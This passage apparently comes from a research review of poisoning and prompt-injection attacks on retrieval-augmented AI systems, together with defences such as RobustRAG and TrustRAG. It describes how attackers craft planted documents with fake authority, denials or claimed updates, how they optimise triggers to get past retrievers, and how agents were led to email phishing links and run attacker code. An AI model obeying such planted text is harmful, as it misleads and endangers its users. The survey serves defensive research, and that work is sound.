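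In the bottom row, all five retrieved texts were planted, yet the system answered 83% of the questions correctly. With no genuine passage in the prompt, most of those answers presumably came from what Llama had learned in training. This was possible because the dataset was built from Wikipedia, and the model could answer 70% of the questions without any retrieval. It wouldn't work for the shop, whose return period probably isn't in any model's training data. The model might even have learned that many shops allow some other period, and treat the genuine page as the conflicting one. The second stage is therefore likely to be weakest on private documents, which are a common reason to use RAG.

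Without an attack, the full system was more accurate than plain RAG on this dataset (82% against 71%) but took about twice as long to run. The similarity filter alone lowered accuracy to 65%, presumably because genuine passages on the same subject can also resemble one another. Such resemblance could be common on a company wiki, where staff copy policy text from page to page.

An attacker could also try to make the planted texts less alike. Zhou and colleagues tested this with passages that varied in style and argument, and the attack still succeeded at most 9% of the time with Mistral-Nemo-12B. This is encouraging, but they varied the prompts used to write the passages and did not search for texts that would defeat the filter. Pages that back up each other's claims may differ without any effort by the attacker. An official notice and a list of questions for new staff have different layouts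 and wording even when both give 10 days, and the parts of a split payload must differ because each holds a separate piece.

### One passage, one vote

Filters depend on spotting the planted text. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, tried to limit the harm it can do without identifying it. In their system, RobustRAG, the model answers the question from each passage alone, and the software combines the answers. A planted page therefore influences only one answer, whatever it contains. Even if it claims to replace all earlier guidance, it can't affect how the model reads the genuine page, because the two never share a prompt.

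The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. Suppose the retriever returns five passages, and the genuine ones give the return period as 30 days while the planted ones give it as 10. If two passages are planted, 30 days wins by three votes to two, but if three are planted, 10 days wins.

More generally, let *p* be the number of planted passages. Count only the votes from the genuine passages that remain, and let $v_1$ be the number for the leading answer and $v_2$ the number for the runner-up. The attacker can't change the result if

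$$v_1-v_2>p$$

because the most damaging thing that *p* planted passages can do is give all their votes to the runner-up. With two planted passages in the example, $v_1-v_2=3$, which is greater than 2, so the correct answer is certain to win. With three, the difference is only 2 and the guarantee is gone. The rule holds for an attacker who knows everything about the defence, as long as the number of planted passages stays within the bound.

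The example favors the defender because every genuine passage answers the question. If only one does, as may be common on a company wiki, one planted page is enough to tie the vote and two are enough to win it. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider the problem solvable only when useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the answer, which would leave one or two useful passages in every five. In their tests of RobustRAG on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 27% of the time with one planted passage among five, 46% with two and 83% with five.

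Written answers are harder to count than votes because two replies can word the same answer differently, such as "30 days" and "customers have 30 days from purchase". RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each reply, counts each keyword at most once per reply and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. In the default settings, if ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two replies, so one planted passage can't introduce a keyword by itself. If only five produce an answer, the threshold falls to one, and a single planted passage can introduce a keyword. A second method has the model read each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Since no probability can exceed 1, this also limits the influence of any one passage.

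Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of questions for which the answer is provably correct whatever the attacker writes. Mistral-7B had a certified accuracy of 38% on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, when the attacker could plant one of the ten passages from Google Search. Without an attack, its accuracy was 71% with the defense and 69% with plain RAG. On multiple-choice questions, where the software can count votes, certified accuracy was about 70%. It fell to zero when the attacker could plant five of the ten passages.

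The certified figure is a worst case, and actual attacks did less damage. PoisonedRAG's success rate against Mistral on RealtimeQA fell from 80% to 15% or lower, depending on how RobustRAG combined the answers. Responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. Zhou and colleagues measured a slowdown of about twelve times in their own setup, where RobustRAG called the model eleven times per question.

RobustRAG also has no record of authorship, so a member of staff who writes three pages has three votes.

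### Questions that need two documents

Isolating documents from each other can lose correct answers even when nobody attacks. Suppose the customer service team keeps its policy on two wiki pages. One puts kettles in returns class B, and the other gives class B a period of 30 days. Plain RAG can place both pages in one prompt, where the model can combine them. If the model reads the pages separately, neither contains enough to answer the clerk's question. A model that doesn't guess therefore replies "I don't know" to both, and the software has no votes for 30 days to count.

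Isolation would also defeat the split payload described earlier, in which planted pages combine to give kettles a 10-day limit. The honest pages have the same structure as the planted ones, so a system that never reads two pages together can't combine either set.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on questions that a single passage can answer. Zhou and colleagues ran it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Without any attack, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 71% with plain RAG to 54% with RobustRAG, and GPT-4o's fell from 82% to 54%. Isolating the passages probably accounts for only part of the loss, because accuracy also fell on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough. There it dropped from 71% to 61% for Llama and from 76% to 45% for GPT-4o. The keyword step may also lose information, and using five passages instead of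 ten leaves fewer replies to count.

Larger groups are a partial remedy. RobustRAG can group passages that are next to each other in the search ranking into one prompt, so that the model reads two or three together. The clerk's two pages would then help if they fell into the same group. But six passages in groups of two give only three votes, and two planted passages in different groups would control two of them. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting the question instead, so that the system votes first on which class kettles belong to and then on the period for that class, but they left this to future work. If the first vote were wrong, the second would be about the wrong class.

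### Attacks designed around the defence

Apart from RobustRAG's guarantee, all of these results depend on which attacks the researchers chose to run. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that most published tests were too weak because they reused fixed lists of old attacks or ran generic optimisers with small budgets. A real attacker can study a defence and try again after failing. The researchers, several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences this way.

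Their automated attacks ran in a loop that proposed a text, recorded the defended system's response, scored the result and used the score to propose a better text. One version used reinforcement learning to train the proposing model, another used a language model to alter the most successful texts so far, and a third used the target model's gradients to guide the search. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

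Ten of the twelve defences dealt with prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, dealt with users who try to get harmful material from a model, and attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time. The table compares results for the prompt injection defences with a clear earlier figure:

| Defence | Earlier result | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% of attacks succeeded | Above 95% |
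| StruQ | At most 2% of hand-written attacks succeeded | Success in every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign, which also trains the model on attack examples | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel, which tests whether a text makes a model forget a secret key | Almost no attacks missed | Bypassed in every case |

Four other defences were detectors, separate models that flag suspicious text. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The last defence, MELON, runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew fully how it works. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

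Many of the successful texts used authority spoofing. Most attacks on StruQ and similar defences imitated the system's own messages. One text that defeated Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a check that an access policy required before the user's request could proceed. Another, which got past a detector, cited a new company policy on record-keeping. With such texts, the attacker doesn't need to tell the model to abandon its task, because the malicious action is presented as part of it. Detectors also can't easily flag these texts, because genuine workplace documents often contain policies and required steps.

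The percentages don't apply directly to the shop. The tests placed the hostile text directly in front of the model, so it did not have to be retrieved first. The automated attacks also needed many attempts and feedback, which in some cases was the detector's confidence score. Someone who can edit a wiki but can't use the assistant has neither. Success rates can't be compared across defences, because Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's original test where they could. The study does show that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a defence is secure.

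Defenders had already conceded much of this in their original papers. Hines and colleagues wrote that Spotlighting was not perfectly secure, and Chen and colleagues called for more research on optimised attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected their trained model to still be vulnerable to powerful attacks. Chawin Sitawarin, who co-wrote StruQ, also worked on the study that broke it.

Nasr and colleagues may not have tested Spotlighting at its strongest. They describe the version they attacked as using delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against in favour of datamarking or encoding. Random markers would make the boundary harder to forge, but they would probably help less against text that doesn't forge the boundary and is instead written to look like a required step in the user's task.

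Nasr and colleagues accept that imperfect detectors can still be worth having, since they are easy to install and stop careless attackers. Wallace and colleagues see training as one layer of defence among several, to be combined with limits on the surrounding system, such as asking the user to approve certain actions. Later work developed both detectors and system-level limits.

None of the twelve defences was a similarity filter or a vote over passages, so it remains an open question how TrustRAG would fare against an attacker who optimises texts to look unrelated. RobustRAG's guarantee, by contrast, already covers attackers who know how it works. To escape the guarantee, they need to get more planted passages into the results, which may only require writing another page on a wiki that any employee can edit.

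## 2025–2026: Documents that claim authority to change an answer

Some of the texts that Nasr and colleagues used against defences cited a company policy or a required check to make a model take an action. Changing an answer requires less, since the false notice on the shop's wiki only has to make the assistant prefer 10 days over 30. The notice's heading, "Official notice", will help only if models give weight to how authoritative a source appears.

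Several attacks published in 2025 and 2026 assume that models give more weight to documents that claim authority. These attacks often succeed with a single planted document, but it is hard to tell how much of that success comes from the claim of authority and how much from the document answering the question well.

### Text from the user and text from the database

*LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on conflicting sources, which found that models favour the passage most relevant to the question and that fluent wording also matters. The paper's own study examines whether a text's origin, the user or the database, affects how much models trust it.

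The researchers started with reading-comprehension questions whose answers appear in a Wikipedia passage. For each question, they made a second passage with a different answer, such as another person's name, and had a language model reword it so that the two passages otherwise carried the same information. They put one passage in the user's question and the other in the retrieved text. The equivalent in the shop example would be a clerk typing "I heard it was 10 days" while the retriever returns the genuine page.

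Let $R_{\text{user}}$ be the share of wrong answers when the user's passage contains the error, and $R_{\text{database}}$ the share when the retrieved passage does. Li and colleagues define authority bias as

$$B=\left|R_{\text{user}}-R_{\text{database}}\right|$$

All six models tested, including ChatGPT-3.5, Mistral and two sizes of Llama 2, answered incorrectly more often when the user was wrong, up to about three times as often. Llama 3 8B showed the same preference in a later test.

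Despite its name, this bias is only weakly relevant to authority spoofing. Neither passage claimed an official source, so the study can't show whether such a claim would have helped. The preference also works against an attacker who can only plant documents, because the models favoured the user's text over retrieved text. Part of the preference may be due to the order of the text. In the example that Li and colleagues illustrate, the user's text comes before the retrieved chunks, and a model might favour whatever it reads first.

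### AuthChain: an evidence passage and an endorsement

PoisonedRAG usually planted five texts for each question, enough to fill the results. An attacker with only one document has to beat the genuine passages beside it as well as anything the model already knows. Chang and colleagues designed AuthChain for this case, and in particular for questions that connect several facts. It builds the document in five steps, with GPT-4 doing the writing:

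1. GPT-4 reads the target question and lists the kind of answer it asks for, the main things it mentions and how they relate. For the clerk's question, the answer is a length of time and the things are a customer, a return and a kettle.
2. GPT-4 writes a passage of up to 100 words that supports the false answer.
3. A second call checks whether the passage covers everything on the list. If it doesn't, a third call revises it. The passages needed 1.3 rounds on average.
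4. Another call adds a sentence of up to 30 words in which a recognised institution, with a recent or near-future date, confirms the false answer.
5. The attacker joins the passage to the sentence and adds the result to the corpus.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is which French pilot flew a plane called *L'Oiseau Blanc*. The correct answer is Charles Nungesser, but the attacker wants the system to answer Georges Guynemer. The planted document describes Guynemer's supposed flight in some detail and adds that an international aviation body will confirm it in 2025. A careful reader might doubt the document because it claims to know in advance what the body will confirm.

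Chang and colleagues tested six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 in its 8B and 70B sizes, and DeepSeek-V3. They kept PoisonedRAG's questions, its five retrieved texts and its measure of success, but planted only one document per question. These are the averages over the six models:

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG, one text | HijackRAG, which adds an instruction | AuthChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59.5% | 56.0% | 87.0% |
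| MS-MARCO | 44.8% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| Natural Questions | 56.2% | 43.7% | 77.8% |

The paper reports gains of 21.7% to 46.5% over the two earlier attacks. These are percentage points, and the upper figure looks like a small error, since the model-by-model results give 45.5. The relative gain over PoisonedRAG on MS-MARCO would be 82%.

The attack doesn't need GPT-4 to write the documents either. When Chang and colleagues used open models instead, success on HotpotQA fell by at most nine points for any target model.

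They then tested two defences. InstructRAG gives the model explanations of how retrieved documents lead to a correct answer, to teach it to discount misleading ones. AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows, combine that with the retrieved texts and answer from whichever source seems more reliable. Averaged over the models, AuthChain still succeeded on 39% to 46% of questions under InstructRAG, depending on the dataset, and on 29% to 41% under AstuteRAG. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 8% to 16% under AstuteRAG.

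Both defences therefore removed around half or more of AuthChain's successes. AstuteRAG, like TrustRAG's second stage, relies on what the model already knows, so it would probably do worse on the shop's private documents.

### Naming the correct answer and denying it

AuthChain never mentions the correct answer, presumably because mentioning it might prompt the model to give it. *DenialRAG*, from August 2026, tests the opposite approach, planting a passage that names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it.

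In at most 100 words, the passage states the false answer, includes the question's main terms, presents the correct answer as a mistake and explains why people believe it, and ends by citing a record or institution. In the paper's example, the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes and the attacker wants the answer to be 24. The planted passage attributes the figure of 23 to early summaries that counted a two-part finale once, and cites updated network records. As in PoisonedRAG, the attacker also puts the target question at the front to make the passage more likely to be retrieved.

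A page on the shop's wiki could do the same by claiming that the familiar 30 days comes from an old leaflet that combined the return and exchange periods. This is harder for a model to handle than a bare claim of 10 days, because it also accounts for the 30 days on the genuine page.

The experiment compared single-document attacks on eight models, using only questions that the system had answered correctly without an attack. One of them was CorruptRAG, the attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which presents the correct answer as out of date. The table gives success rates averaged over the three datasets:

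| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text | AuthChain | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 79% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |

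AuthChain beat the plain PoisonedRAG text by 17 points on Mistral-7B and by 26 on Llama-3.1-8B, but it had no advantage on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. *DenialRAG* suggests that stronger models may be better at discounting an invented authority that contradicts their existing knowledge. That seems plausible, but resistance doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next. GPT-5.2 was easier to mislead than the older GPT-4o with all four attacks.

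The absolute success rates also evidently depend a good deal on the choice of questions and other details of the set-up. Chang and colleagues reported rates of 81% to 88% for AuthChain on GPT-4o, compared with 38% to 67% here. Both studies use PoisonedRAG's measure, which counts a reply as a success even if it mentions the false answer only to reject it. Passages that present the correct and false answers side by side seem especially likely to produce such replies.

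Adding genuine passages did little to reduce the planted passage's effect. When *DenialRAG* raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 20, with only one planted, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions went from 89% to 93% for Mistral-7B and from 88% to 83% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also didn't matter whether the planted passage came first or last among five. Many of the other passages probably didn't answer the question, as with the larger result sets in the PoisonedRAG experiments.

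RobustRAG, which reads each passage separately, was one of the more dependable defences. On GPT-4o-mini, it cut DenialRAG's success rate to 12% on Natural Questions and 7% on MS-MARCO, though the rate was still 31% on HotpotQA. AstuteRAG's results varied much more by model. It reduced the attack's success rate to 8% on every dataset with GPT-5.2, left it at 75% or higher with Mistral-7B, and made almost no difference with DeepSeek-V4-flash.

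### Claiming that the facts have changed

CorruptRAG was by far the most successful of these four attacks on GPT-5.5, at 79%. *DenialRAG* offers a reason. A model that has learned that a season has 23 episodes can recognise a claim of 24 as false. If a passage instead says that the old answer was right until recently, what the model learned doesn't contradict the claim, because the change could have happened after its training.

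Rejecting all such claims would defeat much of the purpose of retrieval, which is to supply facts newer than the model. A shop does sometimes change its return period, and the model would have to accept the genuine page announcing the change while rejecting a false one that would look a lot like it.

*ToxicRAG*, from September 2026, turns the claimed update into a longer story. Its document gives the previously accepted answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and lists institutions that supposedly now agree on the new one. By default, the attacker asks for 15 institutions and a maximum of 220 words. In the paper's example, the document claims that earlier cast lists named Greg Wise as Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected the record and several film archives now credit Hugh Grant with the role.

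Before planting the document, the attacker gives a language model only that document and asks it the target question. If the reply doesn't contain the false answer, the model revises the document, up to twice. This is much the same test as PoisonedRAG's generation condition, and it needs no access to the system under attack.

As with PoisonedRAG's matching passages, the agreement comes from one author, but here it is only a statement in a single document. A system that counted votes by document would give it one vote. Later work plants several documents that support one another, which gives the model separate documents to compare.

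ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO, across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A language model judged the replies and counted an attack as successful only if the reply adopted the false answer and the system had not given that answer without the attack. ToxicRAG had the highest success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, leading the next-best attack by up to 11 percentage points, and tied with CorruptRAG in the other.

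Those leads are not very solid. The study indexed only a small sample of each dataset. For Natural Questions, it indexed 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half the corpus was planted. The attacks may also have been tested on different questions, and each figure comes from a single run. *ToxicRAG* does not claim statistical significance.

Its own results show how much such runs can vary. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, ToxicRAG's success rate is 88% in the main comparison but 71% in a separate test of retrievers, which appears to use the same settings for one retriever. This 17-point gap is larger than any of ToxicRAG's leads.

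A planted document evidently doesn't need to be the top search result to change the answer, as long as it reaches the prompt. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions in the PoisonedRAG test and only 47% in the ToxicRAG test. But with Llama 3 8B, PoisonedRAG succeeded 32% of the time and ToxicRAG 88%. This finding is probably more robust because the difference is so large.

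### An invented news outlet

All of these attackers know the target question and write a short text to match it. The attacker in *MIRAGE* does not know the question and starts from a genuine long document, such as a medical article. A language model rewrites the document so that a false claim fits the surrounding text. The attacker then uses a model to generate several kinds of reader and the questions they might ask, and works those questions into the document.

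The last stage repeats for at most 20 rounds. In each round, one model answers questions using a draft and another document, a second judges whether the draft misled the first, and a third uses the judge's reasons to write better drafts. With GPT-4o mini as the target and biomedical articles as the corpus, the retriever returned the planted document among its top five for 75.7% of questions. When retrieved, the document misled the model 78.3% of the time, so the attack succeeded on about 59% of questions.

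The finished documents looked ordinary. When *MIRAGE* asked GPT-4o mini to pick out planted documents, it caught 2.6% of them.

*MIRAGE* also includes a small live test of whether a strong model would notice that a source had no reputation. The researchers set up a website called Global Policy Wire, made it look like a specialist news outlet, and published planted documents on it. They then questioned GPT-5 thinking, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, with web search available.

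The researchers placed the page's address among the candidates the model could choose from, rather than waiting for a search engine to find the site. The test therefore shows how the model evaluated a source it was offered, not whether an unknown site could reach those candidates by itself. An attacker would first have to get the page into the search results, which may well be harder.

In one case the question concerned US sanctions. The planted page attributed them to a power to refuse visas under Section 7031(c), while the Treasury's own page described the blocking of assets. GPT-5 thinking had the Treasury page available but still repeated the visa detail and cited Global Policy Wire alongside established news organisations in the short answer at the top of its reply.

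The case in *MIRAGE* shows that a capable model with access to a government source could still pass on a claim from a site created only for the experiment. *MIRAGE* concludes that the model trusted this unknown site as much as a verified news agency, but one case can't establish that. There was no comparison page making the same claim in a less professional style, so the site's resemblance to a news outlet may have had little to do with the result. The model might also have accepted the false detail as an addition to the official account, rather than as a competing claim.

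### How much of the effect is authority?

An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much worse it performs. Chang and colleagues planted AuthChain's evidence passage and its authority sentence separately. The table gives success rates averaged over the six models, with the share of questions for which the retriever found the planted text in brackets:

| Dataset | Evidence passage alone | Authority sentence alone | Both |
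|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 72.5% (99%) | 77.3% (99%) | 87.0% (98%) |
| MS-MARCO | 56.7% (89%) | 58.0% (68%) | 81.5% (91%) |
| Natural Questions | 61.8% (93%) | 55.2% (65%) | 77.8% (94%) |

The authority sentence seems to have been the more persuasive part, and the much longer passage seems to have helped mainly by getting the document into the prompt. The two parts appear about equally useful overall, but the retriever missed the sentence for about a third of the questions in two of the datasets. Assuming the attack worked only when the retriever found the text, the sentence succeeded in about 85% of those cases on both Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, while the passage succeeded in about 66% and 64%, respectively.

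That result still doesn't isolate the effect of authority, because the sentence that names an institution also states the false answer outright and repeats the main terms of the question. Nobody tested a plain sentence that did the same without naming an institution, which might have worked nearly as well.

In a second experiment, Chang and colleagues used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without retrieval. For each question, they replaced the correct answer in a genuine document with a false one, then tested the altered document with and without added authority signals. When genuine and false documents were equally common, the signals raised the attack's average success rate across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 32% to 61%. With three genuine documents for every false one, the signals raised it from 9% to 45%.

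These effects are large even when genuine documents are in the majority, as a defender would hope. The same difficulty remains, because the authority signals come with a second, clearer statement of the false answer, which an altered document may otherwise mention only once, in passing.

Clear wording has an effect of its own. In a companion test, Chang and colleagues rewrote genuine documents to cover every part of the question, without adding an endorsement. Accuracy against an equal number of planted documents rose from 80% to 88%. This gain is smaller than the one from authority signals, but the two tests used different documents and measured different outcomes, so the difference between the gains doesn't measure the effect of authority.

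*DenialRAG*'s ablation points more towards the argument than the source. The average over three datasets and four models was 75% for the full passage. Success changed as follows when the researchers altered one part:

| Change to the passage | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| One plain sentence of denial in place of the full explanation | 71% |
| Denial without naming the correct answer | 67% |
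| Main terms of the question left out | 65% |
| Denial moved to the end | 63% |
| No denial, only the false answer | 58% |

The passage with a one-sentence denial seems to omit both the explanation and the closing appeal to an institution, yet its success rate fell by less than five points. If it does omit the appeal, the appeal can't have added much to this attack beyond what the denial already did. A version that removed only the appeal would have settled this, but none was tested. Leaving out the question's terms lowered the success rate by about ten points, probably in part because the retriever then found the passage less often.

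*ToxicRAG* varied the number of institutions from 5 to 25 and found that it made little difference. Five may already be as convincing as 25, or the names may have no effect and the story of a changed fact may explain the results. A version with no institutions would have distinguished these explanations, but the experiment never used fewer than five. In *MIRAGE*, adding the judge's feedback on persuasion to the loop raised success among retrieved documents from 61% to 78%. That feedback covered citations to institutions, precise figures, recent dates, claims of consensus and the dismissal of contrary evidence together.

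In a better experiment, researchers could plant three versions of the same false page, each with an added sentence of the same length that repeats the false answer. The sentence would credit the answer to a recognised institution in one version, to an anonymous forum user in another and to nobody in the third. If the retriever returned all three equally often, any difference in their effect would be due to the named source.

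If these attacks succeed mainly because they name an institution, a system could weaken them by removing claims of official status that it can't verify. But if they succeed mainly because they state the false answer directly, removing "Official notice" from the shop's false page wouldn't stop the assistant from answering "10 days".

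## 2025–2026: Whether planted documents reach real systems

The false notice on the shop's wiki can mislead the assistant only if its author can edit the wiki and the retriever returns the notice for the clerk's question. Many experiments skip one or both of these steps. Greshake and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues, and the live test in *MIRAGE* all gave the model the hostile text or its address directly. PoisonedRAG used a real retriever, but the researchers had write access to the dataset.

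Such results may be weak evidence of real risk, because a hostile text does no harm unless a system retrieves it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), by Chang, Bao and colleagues, a different team from the one that designed AuthChain, raises this objection against most earlier tests of indirect prompt injection. In some of those tests, the hostile text is in the user's latest email and the user asks about that email. In others, the researchers build the corpus around a single malicious text, or the attack works only if the user's question contains special trigger words.

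The objection that tests skip the retrieval step applies to some products more than others. In August 2026, Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* described a laboratory test that fed emails with hidden instructions to one unguarded summariser. That setup is realistic because a summariser that reads every incoming email has no retrieval step for the attacker to get past. The shop's assistant passes only a few chunks out of thousands to the model, so a planted document would first have to be retrieved.

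### Getting past the retriever

Chang and colleagues posted their paper in January 2026 and published it at that year's USENIX Security conference. They used 11 public search datasets of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each, on subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. For each of 100 questions per dataset, they added one hostile text to the corpus and checked whether the retriever returned it among the top five results. The text contained an instruction to answer "Yes" to any question. When nothing was added to help the retriever find the text, it was never returned.

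The similarity formula explains why. Let $s_k$ be the score of the *k*-th best genuine chunk for the question *q*. A planted text *t* enters the top *k* if

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,t)>s_k$$

A document containing only an instruction to the model is unrelated to the user's question, so it scores far below documents on that subject. If a user asks about returns, a wiki page containing only an instruction to reply in verse would rank below almost any page about returns.

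This result applies only to bare instructions, though. The PoisonedRAG experiments showed that a false passage about the right subject is much more likely to be retrieved.

Chang and colleagues divided their hostile text into a trigger fragment, which gets the text retrieved, and an attack fragment, which carries the instructions. PoisonedRAG had made much the same division but used the question itself as the trigger. Chang and colleagues instead used an automated search to find a short string of tokens that moves the whole text closer to the question. The attacker needs only vectors from the embedding model, which commercial providers sell, and doesn't need to see the corpus or the inside of any model. One trigger cost between $0.21 and $0.76 with the commercial models the researchers priced.

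With triggers of 5 to 10 tokens, the retriever returned the hostile text for nearly every question in seven of the 11 datasets. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder, but triggers of about 15 tokens typically raised the retrieval rate above 80%. Copying the question, as PoisonedRAG does, gave a rate of only about 20% on ArguAna.

The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question ($s_k$ in the formula), while the size of the corpus made no visible difference. In NFCorpus, a medical dataset, the fifth-best genuine document had an average score of about 0.64 and the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, the average was 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. A company wiki may therefore be an easy target. If only one page covers returns, the fifth-best chunk for the clerk's question might be about delivery charges, and a planted text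 only has to score higher than that chunk.

An attacker also needs a good guess at which embedding model the system uses. Triggers built for a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, although those built for OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Each trigger targets a particular question, but rewording the question reduced retrieval by less than 10% on most datasets, and building one trigger for several wordings at once recovered the loss. A perplexity filter could detect the original planted texts, but not after a simple adaptation.

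The largest gap is that all of these tests used vector similarity alone. Many systems also match keywords or pass the results through a reranker, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. There is no obvious reason why tokens chosen to score well with one embedding model would also score well with a second model that analyzes the text more closely.

### From the prompt to the action

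The same researchers then tested whether models obeyed the planted text once it reached them. They used 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families, and counted an attack as successful if the system answered "Yes" only when the planted text was in the corpus. A single planted text succeeded close to 100% of the time with most models and datasets, and larger models were no safer. The success rate was zero without the trigger, but the models and the instruction were the same, so this result doesn't show that the models could resist the instruction.

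For a more realistic test, they built an assistant that could search a mailbox, look up contacts, send emails and run code. The mailbox came from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a failed energy company's email. A language model wrote ten questions that the mailbox's owner might plausibly ask, and the researchers planted one hostile email for each. They also tested a team of agents in which one searched the mailbox and others handled files or ran code. The table gives success rates for the version of the attack that combined the trigger with the text of the question:

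| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant give a chosen answer | 16% | 4% |
| Get a phishing link into an outgoing email | 84% | 74% |
| Get the hostile instructions into an outgoing email, so that they spread | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run the attacker's code, single agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run the attacker's code, team of agents | 80% | 36% |

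The retriever returned the planted email at least 98% of the time in every row, so nearly all the variation comes from what the models did next. GPT-4o almost never ran the code when it worked alone but usually ran it as part of a team of agents. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code never saw the hostile email, only a request from a teammate it had reason to trust.

Both models date from 2024, and ten questions about one person's mailbox is a small sample. The automated search was also less necessary here than in the large datasets. An email that began with the user's question reached the top five every time for all but one of the goals, even though the agents often reworded the question before searching. An attacker who can guess what the user will ask may therefore find it quite easy to get a planted document retrieved.

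The researchers also ran the version that sceptics object to, with the hostile text placed directly in front of the agents. The GPT-4o team ran the code 58% of the time when given the text directly and 80% when it had to retrieve the email. GPT-4o-mini, however, spread the instructions 83% of the time when given the text directly and 64% with retrieval. The retrieved emails also contained the question, which may have made them look more relevant to the task. Tests that skip retrieval can therefore understate the risk as well as overstate it.

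### A success rate with two parts

For an attack that uses one planted document, the overall success rate is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{obeyed}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

*raginject*, an open-source tool that tests RAG systems with planted instructions, reports the two stages separately. The sample report in its documentation has 52 attacks. The retriever returned 19 of the planted documents and the model obeyed 11 of those 19:

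$$\frac{19}{52}\times\frac{11}{19}=\frac{11}{52}\approx 21\%$$

These numbers illustrate the format of the report and do not measure any real system, but they show how a low overall rate can mislead. The model resisted 8 of the 19 attacks it received, or 42%, and never saw the other 33. Someone who saw only the 21% might wrongly conclude that it had resisted 79% of the attacks. The tool leaves the 33 out of its score because they did not test the defence.

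The distinction matters because the two rates can change separately. Suppose two shops each measure an overall rate of 21%. In the first, the retriever returns 21% of the planted pages and the model follows the instructions in all of them. In the second, the retriever returns every planted page and the model follows the instructions in 21% of them. If an attacker writes pages that the retriever always returns, the first shop's rate rises to 100% and the second's stays at 21%. This assumes that rewriting a page for the retriever doesn't affect whether the model follows its instructions, which the email tests suggest is only roughly true.

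A small change to a planted page can make it much more likely to be retrieved. The documentation for *raginject* describes a test on a corpus of 3,914 pages in which the tool copied a genuine page on the right subject and inserted a hostile instruction. The copy reached the top four results about half the time. With the question added at the front, it did so in all 12 attempts.

How often models obey planted documents varies just as widely. In the tool's own benchmark, which gives the documents directly to the model, attack success rates without a defence ranged from 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding a single defensive system prompt lowered the range to 0–25% across the five models tested. The documentation warns against treating the results as a safety ranking because they come from one fixed set of attacks and one judge.

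A small test corpus can also inflate the first rate, because almost any document can reach the top five when there are only a few dozen. *ToxicRAG*'s success rates, which come from small indexes, would probably be lower in a large corpus.

### An invented person

None of these tests shows whether outsiders can write to the collections that commercial products search. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *The RAG Paradox* that many products reveal this by listing their sources. The lists let users check answers, but an attacker can also use them to find sites that accept contributions from anyone.

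To test whether planted documents reach real systems, researchers invented a person with an unusual name and published a profile of that person on LinkedIn and Wikipedia. ChatGPT and Perplexity both repeated the invented details. The researchers didn't need to break into anything or know how either product's retriever worked.

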